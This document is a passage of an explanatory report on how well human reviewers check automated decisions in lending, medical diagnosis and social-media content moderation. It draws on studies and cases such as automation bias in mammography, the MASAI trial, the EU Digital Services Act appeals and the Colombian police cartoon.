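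If the officers had acted on good private information, the companies they upgraded should later have repaid better than the model predicted. But the adjustments predicted loan performance only weakly. Brown and colleagues think that officers were mostly protecting their clients from fluctuations in credit terms. The number of overrides shouldn't be used as proof of good review, because officers can override often and add little information.

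Discretion worked better in an experiment reported in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020). The participants were companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit and use software to assess those customers. The researchers randomly gave some of these lenders a slider to adjust the software's assessment, and their credit portfolios performed better than those of the lenders without it. A supplier may know that a customer has lost a big contract before the loss appears in any database, so its judgement can be right when the software is wrong.

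A score can also make people work harder. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a randomised trial in the credit committees of a bank that lends to small businesses. The committees became more productive when they received scores, and they put in more effort even when they only expected one. Someone who knows that their judgement can soon be compared with a score has a reason to read the file properly. The result is evidence against the view that scores make reviewers lazy, but the bank had relied on personal judgement until then, so its staff already knew how to assess a borrower without a score.

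### Entering figures until the score passes

Some banks let the score alone decide, but the officer still enters the data and may be able to enter it again. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied more than 240,000 loan applications at a major European bank. The bank based its decisions solely on supposedly hard facts and rewarded its officers for the volume of loans they made.

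Officers could enter an applicant's details, see the resulting score, change the details and recalculate it. They recalculated more often when an application narrowly missed the cut-off. After the bank moved the cut-off, they did so more often for applications that narrowly missed the new one.

Loans that took many attempts defaulted more often than other loans with the same final score, which suggests that officers were choosing figures to get the loans approved. If officers had only been correcting mistakes, the two groups should have performed equally well. Some of the repeated attempts could still be innocent, because an officer whose client narrowly fails has a good reason to look for a forgotten source of income, and finding one makes the score more accurate.

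In these cases the person introduced errors into the score instead of checking for them. Suppose a supervisor sees an application with a passing score and an officer's recommendation. Both come from the officer, so they aren't independent reasons to lend. If the officer has inflated the applicant's income, both are wrong. A second approval from a colleague who reads only the final version would add little. It would be better to compare the first set of figures with the last, or to get a payslip directly from the employer.

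The SCHUFA judgment does not address this problem. A court could find that the score determined the decision without learning that an officer had manipulated the score. Here the manipulation helped applicants get loans, though some later defaulted. An officer could use the same method to deny a loan to someone they disliked, for example by leaving out a source of income.

### The lenders' case against discretion

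Lenders reply that more human judgement would often mean worse decisions. The best evidence is *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), an experiment that randomly assigned car loan applications to an algorithm or to human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned about 10 percent more profit each and defaulted less often. Its advantage was greater for complicated loans, where people might have been expected to help most.

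Discretion can also let bias back in. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a British lender of expensive short-term loans that assigned applicants to examiners more or less at random. Among barely approved applicants, immigrants and older people brought in more long-term profit than others, so the examiners must have held them to a higher standard. The bias disappeared when the researchers used the short-term measure the lender used to judge its examiners, so the examiners' incentives probably caused much of it.

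This evidence is strong for standard consumer loans, where an officer typically knows little that isn't already in the data. It is weaker for business lending, given what Costello and colleagues found. Automation also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared American mortgage borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender and found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest. On one major class of mortgages, the gap was about as large at online lenders as at traditional ones.

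Average profit is also a poor guide to the case of an applicant whose file includes somebody else's debt. A lender could have an employee examine documents from people who dispute their data and keep its cut-off for everyone else. The employee would be checking a specific fact, which requires much less intuition than predicting whether a stranger will repay.

### Reasons without a reviewer

US law instead requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal but lets software make the decision alone. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. When the applicant's score was too low, the lender must name what lowered it, such as missed payments or too much existing debt, because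 failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a credit agency's report. The lender must name the agency, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the person how to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, which is almost exactly what SCHUFA told OQ. The gap that worried the European judges is smaller in the United States, because the lender must give its reasons even if it bought the score from somebody else.

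These notices make the applicant the source of further evidence, and applicants have a strong motive to look for it. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about a thousand people checked their credit reports with expert help. One in five found an error that a credit reporting agency corrected after they disputed it. For about one in twenty participants, the correction raised their score enough that they might have got a cheaper loan. Most people who are refused credit have no expert to help them, and the lender does not have to reopen the application once the report has been corrected.

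## Medicine: second readers and the machine's finding

A doctor who doubts a computer's recommendation can usually find out more by examining the patient again, ordering another test or asking a colleague. US law relies on this ability in exempting some medical software from regulation. A program that helps doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment would normally count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts it if, among other things, doctors can check the reasons for its recommendations.

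### The FDA's independent-review test

The Act sets four conditions for the exemption, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets them for developers. The program must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as test results or published guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. Finally, it must be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software when making decisions about a patient.

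The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current version on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the agency did not ask for public comment on the revision, which is unusual for changes of this size. Software for urgent decisions still fails the test, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasons. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape regulation, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours cannot. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has left open where the line between urgent and other decisions lies.

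The FDA cites automation bias as the reason for its limit on urgent software, and expects this bias to grow when people have no time to consider other information. For other software, it recommends that developers describe the program's inputs, method and validation studies in plain language and show which of the patient's data are missing. Some developers may also need to run usability tests. But the FDA sets no minimum for the share of wrong recommendations that doctors must catch.

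The word "independently" describes the doctor's review, much as it describes the investigation in the US law on computer matching. The condition therefore requires human review, not corroboration. A doctor who reads the guideline behind a recommendation can see whether the recommendation follows from it. But if the patient's record lists the wrong diagnosis, the recommendation may follow from the guideline and still be wrong.

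### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors respond to a recommendation when they can read its sources. They built CORA, a language model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers medical questions with links to its sources. Forty-six doctors in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and answered again.

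The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. This is good evidence for CORA. The doctors did not simply copy it, since they kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong.

The citations made a large difference in those 48 cases. Doctors who saw no support for CORA's wrong answer in the cited sources kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported CORA's answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

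The citations deserved some weight. On the 192 questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them judged that a source supported its answer, and 65.8 percent of the time when they didn't. These figures imply that the doctors found support for about 85 percent of CORA's right answers and 46 percent of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.9. A supportive citation was fairly weak evidence that the answer was right, yet most doctors who saw one abandoned their own correct answer.

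The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so a doctor already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read the source generously. Even so, the result raises doubts about the FDA's test, because these doctors had the sources in front of them, faced no emergency, and had to assess each source before deciding. CORA produced the answer and also selected the passages they read.

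### Mammograms with false suggestions

Software that analyses images cannot use the exemption, however well it explains its findings. Radiologists who work with it still serve as a check on those findings, and *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled test of that check. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and placed each in a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the patient's next steps. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

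| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions much better than their junior colleagues. Yet these radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that tends to send healthy women for more tests.

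These percentages probably exaggerate what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying them directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Ten correct suggestions in a row also gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Because they saw a suggestion with every image, the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misjudged without one.

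*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more recent trial that did include that comparison. Pathologists diagnosed tissue samples with and without a real AI system. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120 (about 78 percent). But in 81 of those 93, the diagnosis without AI had been wrong too. A correct diagnosis became an incorrect one in only 12 cases.

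A real system tends to fail on difficult samples, which pathologists also get wrong, whereas Dratsch and colleagues could attach a false suggestion to an easy image. Hiding the AI's answer would have prevented at most 12 of the 93 shared errors in the pathology trial. To catch the other 81, a hospital would have needed a better pathologist or a different kind of evidence, such as a genetic test of the tissue. Across the whole trial, the AI improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

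### Language models that give wrong advice

One possible remedy is to train doctors in the weaknesses of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors were given access to unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

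Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap in correct diagnoses was 18.3 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If it did no harm in the other three, the gap in the cases where it contained errors was about 37 points.

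The doctors could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Even a doctor who ignored a flawed recommendation missed the help that the other group received.

A 2026 trial tested warnings on 72 doctors trained in AI. The researchers again planted errors in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on medical tests and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each recommendation. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

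The traffic light was itself a second piece of evidence, because it averaged the ratings of three language models from different developers. The researchers had written the errors themselves, so the three models had no particular reason to share them, and this favoured the light. If ChatGPT had made a mistake on its own, other models might make the same one, and the light could then turn green for a wrong answer. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's natural errors.

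How the software presents its answer matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 by itself, at the top of a ranked list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI.

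Radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses gave its top diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. With a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 25 to 31 percent. The difference is surprising because a list reminds the doctor of alternatives, and the FDA treats a ranked list of options as support for a doctor's judgement. Perhaps the other diagnoses made the first one look carefully chosen.

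The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the radiologists faced different errors in each format. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning led to the right diagnosis in 80 percent of cases, while the first diagnosis on its list was right in 65 percent. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. In an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and images meant to explain the advice did not remove the effect.

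### Doctors who trust the software too little

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image, and sometimes also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, since most of these diseases have no definitive test.

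The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. They moved their answers towards the AI's, which helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their answers.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their reading, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

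An invented example shows how these mistakes interact. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease (odds of 1 to 9). A radiologist sees a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability to 40 percent. The AI then reports the disease. On its own, this report would also have a ratio of 6, but it is based mostly on the same shadow, so it adds a ratio of only 1.5, and the correct probability is 50 percent. A radiologist who multiplies the odds by 6 both times arrives at 80 percent.

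One way to model automation neglect is to take the square root of the AI's ratio, which turns 6 into about 2.4 and brings the radiologist to 62 percent. That is still too high if the AI responded to the same shadow as the radiologist, but too low if it detected something the radiologist missed, when the right figure would be 80 percent. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would correct the second error but worsen the first, so they need to know what the AI's finding was based on.

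Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most patients are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, made a similar case with the physician Eric Topol in an editorial, announced by RSNA (2025), that called for a clear separation of roles. This arrangement would fail both a human-review rule and a corroboration rule for patients the AI handles alone. But it would stop hospitals from counting a radiologist's agreement as a second opinion when the radiologist has already seen the AI's estimate.

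The reluctance to trust AI may not last. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a US hospital system that introduced software to find blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots that the software reported in the first year, and 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully.

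Death rates stayed roughly the same while the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. This is somewhat reassuring, but deaths are a crude measure of missed or wrongly diagnosed clots. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots, while others rejected almost none. Unless their patients were very different, at least one of these groups must have been using the software badly, but the rejection rates alone cannot show which.

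### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening used second readers long before it used AI. Many European programmes have two specialists read every mammogram, and in England a third reader or a panel settles disagreements about whether to recall a woman for more tests. At some English centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision, while at others the computer hides it. Records of 1.1 million women screened in England between 2012 and 2014 therefore show how much the second opinion depends on the first.

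When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6 percent of cases if that decision was hidden and 33.0 percent if it was visible. When the first reader saw no problem, hiding the decision made almost no difference. A colleague's suspicion seems to make the second reader accept weaker signs of cancer, much as the label "same person" lowered the threshold of people comparing faces. Readers expect an all-clear for about 95 percent of women, so they learn little from seeing one.

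The influence is real but much smaller than in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Readers in England each examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and the first reader's opinion is genuine rather than a planted mistake.

Even readers who could not see each other's decisions made many of the same errors. At the centres where decisions were hidden, the first reader wanted to recall 5.1 percent of women, but screening found cancer in only 0.9 percent, so at most 17 percent of the first reader's recalls can have led to a cancer diagnosis. The second reader agreed with 61 percent of the recalls, and so must have repeated more than half of those that led to no diagnosis. Both readers made these errors because they were looking at the same harmless shadows, and hiding the first opinion does not remove this larger source of dependence.

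Hiding the first reader's decision from the second may still be worthwhile. Centres that did so recalled slightly fewer women, 3.96 percent against 4.16, and found about as many cancers. The difference may have other causes, because first readers, who have no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women at these centres. But the same pattern appeared at six centres that used both methods.

The Dutch screening programme found 83 percent of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's opinion and 76 percent when they could, but the independent readings also led to more biopsies of tissue that turned out to be harmless. The programme recalled every woman over whom the readers disagreed, whereas in England a third reader or panel could overrule the reader who had spotted something. An independent second opinion is worth more when a disagreement leads to further tests.

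Sweden's MASAI trial compared ordinary double reading of mammograms with a method in which software assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one method or the other between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

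The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and which doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. This difference could easily be chance. ReachMD puts the ratio of the two rates at 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's purpose was to show that AI did not make the rate more than 20 percent worse, and it succeeded.

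Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other. It correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both, according to epocrates. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* notes that the radiologists' reading work also fell by 44 percent. That reduction means nearly nine in ten mammograms had only one human reader.

This trial is the strongest evidence that AI can improve a medical check overall, even when the human and the machine are not independent. The remaining radiologist worked with the software's help, which should have made automation bias likely, yet the results were at least as good as those of two people. A good explanation is that the software was accurate enough to make up for any deference. It may also detect different things from a second radiologist, who tends to be misled by the same shadows as the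 first. The trial tested the whole method at once, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show how many cancers a radiologist missed because the software had rated the mammogram as low risk.

A regulation requiring two human signatures on every mammogram would have prohibited the method that did better in MASAI. But the trial's result applies to one system, used by Swedish screening radiologists who had learned to read mammograms without it, so it does not show that any AI is safe with any reviewer.

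### Loss of skill

Radiologists who rely on software for years may become worse at checking it. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues, without presenting measurements, that this could also happen to specialists who examine bone marrow for cancer. As the software took over the routine samples, the specialists would see less of the full range of cells and gradually lose the ability to recognise its mistakes.

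The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. In these, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent in the months afterwards.

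Critics replied that the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random. The centres did more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The patients examined without AI in the later period may also have differed from the earlier ones. A few months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they could lose the habit of searching carefully much faster. The study is weak evidence that AI caused the decline, but it is a good reason to run a randomised trial.

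Even a moderate loss of skill would weaken the second check. If the reviewer's error rate in the earlier example doubled from 10 to 20 percent, the share of cases that both the reviewer and the machine get wrong would also double, from 0.5 to 1 percent. Hardly anyone would notice, because the machine would still be right 95 percent of the time and a reviewer who agreed with it would seem to be doing well.

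Younger doctors face a greater risk, since they may never acquire the skill. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, and they had spent much of their careers reading mammograms without modern AI. Hospitals can check whether their staff still have this ability by regularly giving them scans to read without the software. They would need to start before the software arrives to have a baseline.

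## Content moderation and insurance claims: human review in seconds

A radiologist normally looks at a scan before anyone treats the patient. On large social media platforms, software often removes a post first, and a person looks at it only if the user complains. At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors did sign denials before they went out, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

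### From upload to appeal

Platforms detect forbidden posts in two main ways. A *classifier* is a model that estimates how likely a new post is to break a particular rule, based on earlier posts that people have labelled. *Matching* compares a new post with a bank of items the platform has already judged to be violations. The bank typically stores each item as a hash, a numerical fingerprint that lets the software recognise copies quickly. A classifier can identify material nobody has seen before, whereas matching finds only copies and near-copies.

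According to TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed in California, software checks every post before publication. If the software is highly confident that a post breaks the rules, it removes the post. If it is less sure, it sends the post to a human moderator. Moderators also check posts that users report, videos that are becoming popular, and appeals.

TikTok's software can mark suspicious items in a video for the moderator. Some of Meta's reviewers have a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, according to the company's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). These marks may help a moderator notice a small weapon in the background. They also reveal the software's assessment, and in the face-matching experiments described earlier, such a hint made people accept weaker evidence. A platform could measure both effects by hiding the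 marks from a randomly chosen half of its moderators.

### The EU rule on complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms remove posts without human involvement but restricts automation once a user complains. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This sole-basis rule applies only to the minority of users who complain.

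Even for them, it may not guarantee that a person reads the complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) points out that a duty to supervise seems to let staff oversee the process in general without examining each case. That reading is possible but poor, since software could then decide practically every complaint and the words "not solely" would mean very little.

When a platform restricts a post, the DSA also requires it to give the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation, and to send a copy to a public database. The largest platforms must also publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language.

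Enforcement has been slow. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users effectively challenge moderation decisions, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). A 2026 European Parliament question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, asked how the Commission checks that platforms don't leave complaints to software. It cited a report that cases often remained undecided for more than 90 or 180 days.

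A case from India shows what the rule is meant to prevent. An Instagram account posted an AI-generated image of a female public figure, and another user reported it as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, took up the case (Oversight Board, *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures*, 2024).

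### How much the software decides

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3.8 billion decisions from the previous 180 days, 43 percent of them fully automated. The decisions came from 367 platforms, including online shops that remove unsafe products, and the percentage depends on what each platform chooses to call automated.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the reports that eight social media platforms published for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated, although their reports disclosed extensive automation. TikTok labelled 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible because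 X made them on the day the posts appeared. LinkedIn's report listed about 4 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database had only about 150,000. So the 43 percent is probably too low for social media, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

The platforms' own reports suggest that software makes most removal decisions. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. The table, drawn from Facebook's more detailed report for the first half of 2025, shows its EU removals of ordinary posts and comments and what happened when users complained.

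| Reason for removal | Removals | Automated | Complaints | Posts restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16 |
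| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 35 |

Users complained about roughly one removal in ten. Since software made four-fifths of the removals, most of the posts that Facebook took down probably never had a human check. (The match between columns is approximate, because some complaints and restorations concern removals from an earlier period.)

Facebook restored posts much more often in the two categories where software had made nearly all the removals. One explanation is that people make fewer mistakes than the software. Another is that reviewers are more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague, in which case appeals leave some human errors uncorrected. The subject matter could also explain the difference, since nudity has exceptions for art and health that software may overlook. To separate these explanations, Meta would have to send the same posts to reviewers without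 telling them whether the posts had been removed, or whether a person or software had removed them.

### Estimating the time per post

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Social Media Today also reports that Meta's number fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 within 2026. The figures don't include how many posts the moderators review, so any estimate of the time they have for each post depends on assumptions.

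If each of TikTok's moderators reviewed posts for six hours a day, five days a week, for 23 weeks of the half-year, together they would have had about 2.6 million hours. The 5.9 percent of removals that were not automated came to about 6.1 million posts. If people were involved in all of those, they would have had about 25 minutes for each.

But moderators also look at posts they leave up. If they removed one in ten of the posts they saw, they had about two and a half minutes per post. If they removed one in a hundred, they had 15 seconds, and appeals would reduce that further. The published figures are therefore compatible with both careful review and a quick glance. A platform could resolve this by publishing the number of posts its staff reviewed and the median time they spent on each.

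Meta reports a median time of 0.9 hours to settle complaints on Facebook and Instagram. This includes any time a complaint spent waiting, so the reviewer may have needed only a few seconds.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the crest of the national police. It showed three uniformed figures holding batons over their heads, apparently kicking and beating someone. A human reviewer at Meta later added the image to a matching bank by mistake. The software then removed the user's post, which had been up for 16 months, and other copies of the cartoon.

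Other people appealed too. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* reports that 215 users appealed and 98 percent of them succeeded. Yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board. In *Colombian police cartoon* (September 2022), the Board overturned the removal and warned that these banks "can amplify the impact of incorrect decisions".

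The human check worked well for those who appealed. Reviewers caught the mistake about 210 times, a follow rate of roughly 2 percent. But each successful appeal restored only one person's post, and the bank kept removing the cartoon from everyone else's. Anyone counting the removals would have found many apparently consistent decisions, all of which came from one reviewer's error.

An error in a bank can also spread from one company to another. CDT (2022), a US digital rights organisation, notes that Meta takes part in a shared hash database run by an industry counter-terrorism group, and that it is unclear whether Meta's own bank includes those hashes. If several platforms used the same mistaken entry, they would all remove the same post, and a user might reasonably think each company had judged it independently.

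The Board recommended that Meta recheck items in its banks if many people appeal and many of the appeals succeed. Meta agreed to do this in part, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. Its 2025 Facebook report describes a similar procedure, in which unusual numbers of appeals or reversals can lead staff to review an entry again. This should quickly catch a popular cartoon that was banked by mistake. It is much less useful for an image that only two or three people post, or one whose posters are too frightened or embarrassed to appeal.

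### Photographs for a doctor

A father in San Francisco did appeal, without success. The New York Times, which published his story in 2022, identified him only as Mark. In February 2021 his small son's genitals were swollen, and a nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the pictures to Google's cloud storage, where a classifier flagged them as possible child sexual abuse.

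A human reviewer at Google looked at the photographs and did not reject the flag. Google closed Mark's account and reported him, and he lost his email, contacts and phone number. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for the contents of the account, investigated, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had trouble telling him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account. It told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs, and that the account contained another video it considered problematic.

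More time with the picture probably would not have helped the reviewer, because a photograph taken for a doctor can look the same as one taken for a criminal purpose. The independent evidence was in the messages to the clinic and the prescription, which would exist only if Mark was telling the truth. The police looked at evidence beyond the picture and cleared him.

Google could not have waited for such evidence before reporting, since US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material and a delay could leave a child in danger. But closing an account permanently is a separate decision from reporting. Google could have suspended the account, asked for medical records, and reconsidered when the police closed the case.

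### What reversals show

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that by February 2026, EU users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed 30 percent of them, almost 50 million. This is good evidence that complaints often change the result, so the reviews cannot all be nominal.

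These figures do not mean that 30 percent of all removals are wrong, because people are more likely to complain when they feel wronged, which pushes the reversal rate among complaints above the overall error rate. But many people with good grounds never complain, so the number of reversals understates the number of errors. Meta's measure of accuracy also misses these unchallenged errors. It is based on the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed, 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram combined, so every removal that nobody challenged counts as correct.

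For ordinary Facebook content, this share ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese. The software may be worse at Maltese, or Maltese users may appeal more. Staffing could matter too, because a reviewer who can't read a post can't independently judge what it says. Meta listed one reviewer for Maltese, 13 for Slovenian and none for Irish.

According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". If the same rate held in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of its 98 million automated removals in the EU were mistakes.

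Users who lose their complaint can go to an out-of-court dispute body, which the platform does not control. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the Commission. Between April 2025 and March 2026, one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned 59 percent of the 2,907 decisions in which it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with 52 percent of the removals it examined and with 63 percent of the decisions to leave a post up.

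These cases are not a random sample either. Campaign groups submitted more than a thousand of the disputes about posts that platforms had left up, and they presumably chose clear violations. Still, each platform could have reviewed these posts before the dispute, and an outside reviewer who applied the platform's rules disagreed with its decision in most cases.

In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not send the content, so the Appeals Centre ruled for the user by default. Most of these cases were about suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could examine fewer than 150, and it agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of those. Even an independent reviewer cannot check a decision if the company withholds the evidence.

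The decisions are also not binding, and Meta reports implementing 32 percent of the out-of-court decisions it received about Facebook in the first half of 2025. The outside check is therefore much weaker than the 59 percent suggests.

### The platforms' case for automation

Platforms reply that people could not check everything. ITWeb reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5 percent of uploads. This implies roughly 35 billion uploads. If moderators spent ten seconds on each video and worked the hours assumed above, TikTok would need about 280,000 moderators.

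Software is also faster. TikTok says more than 96 percent of the content it removed automatically in 2024 had no views. Human review would either delay publication for everyone or let people see some of the harmful posts before they were removed.

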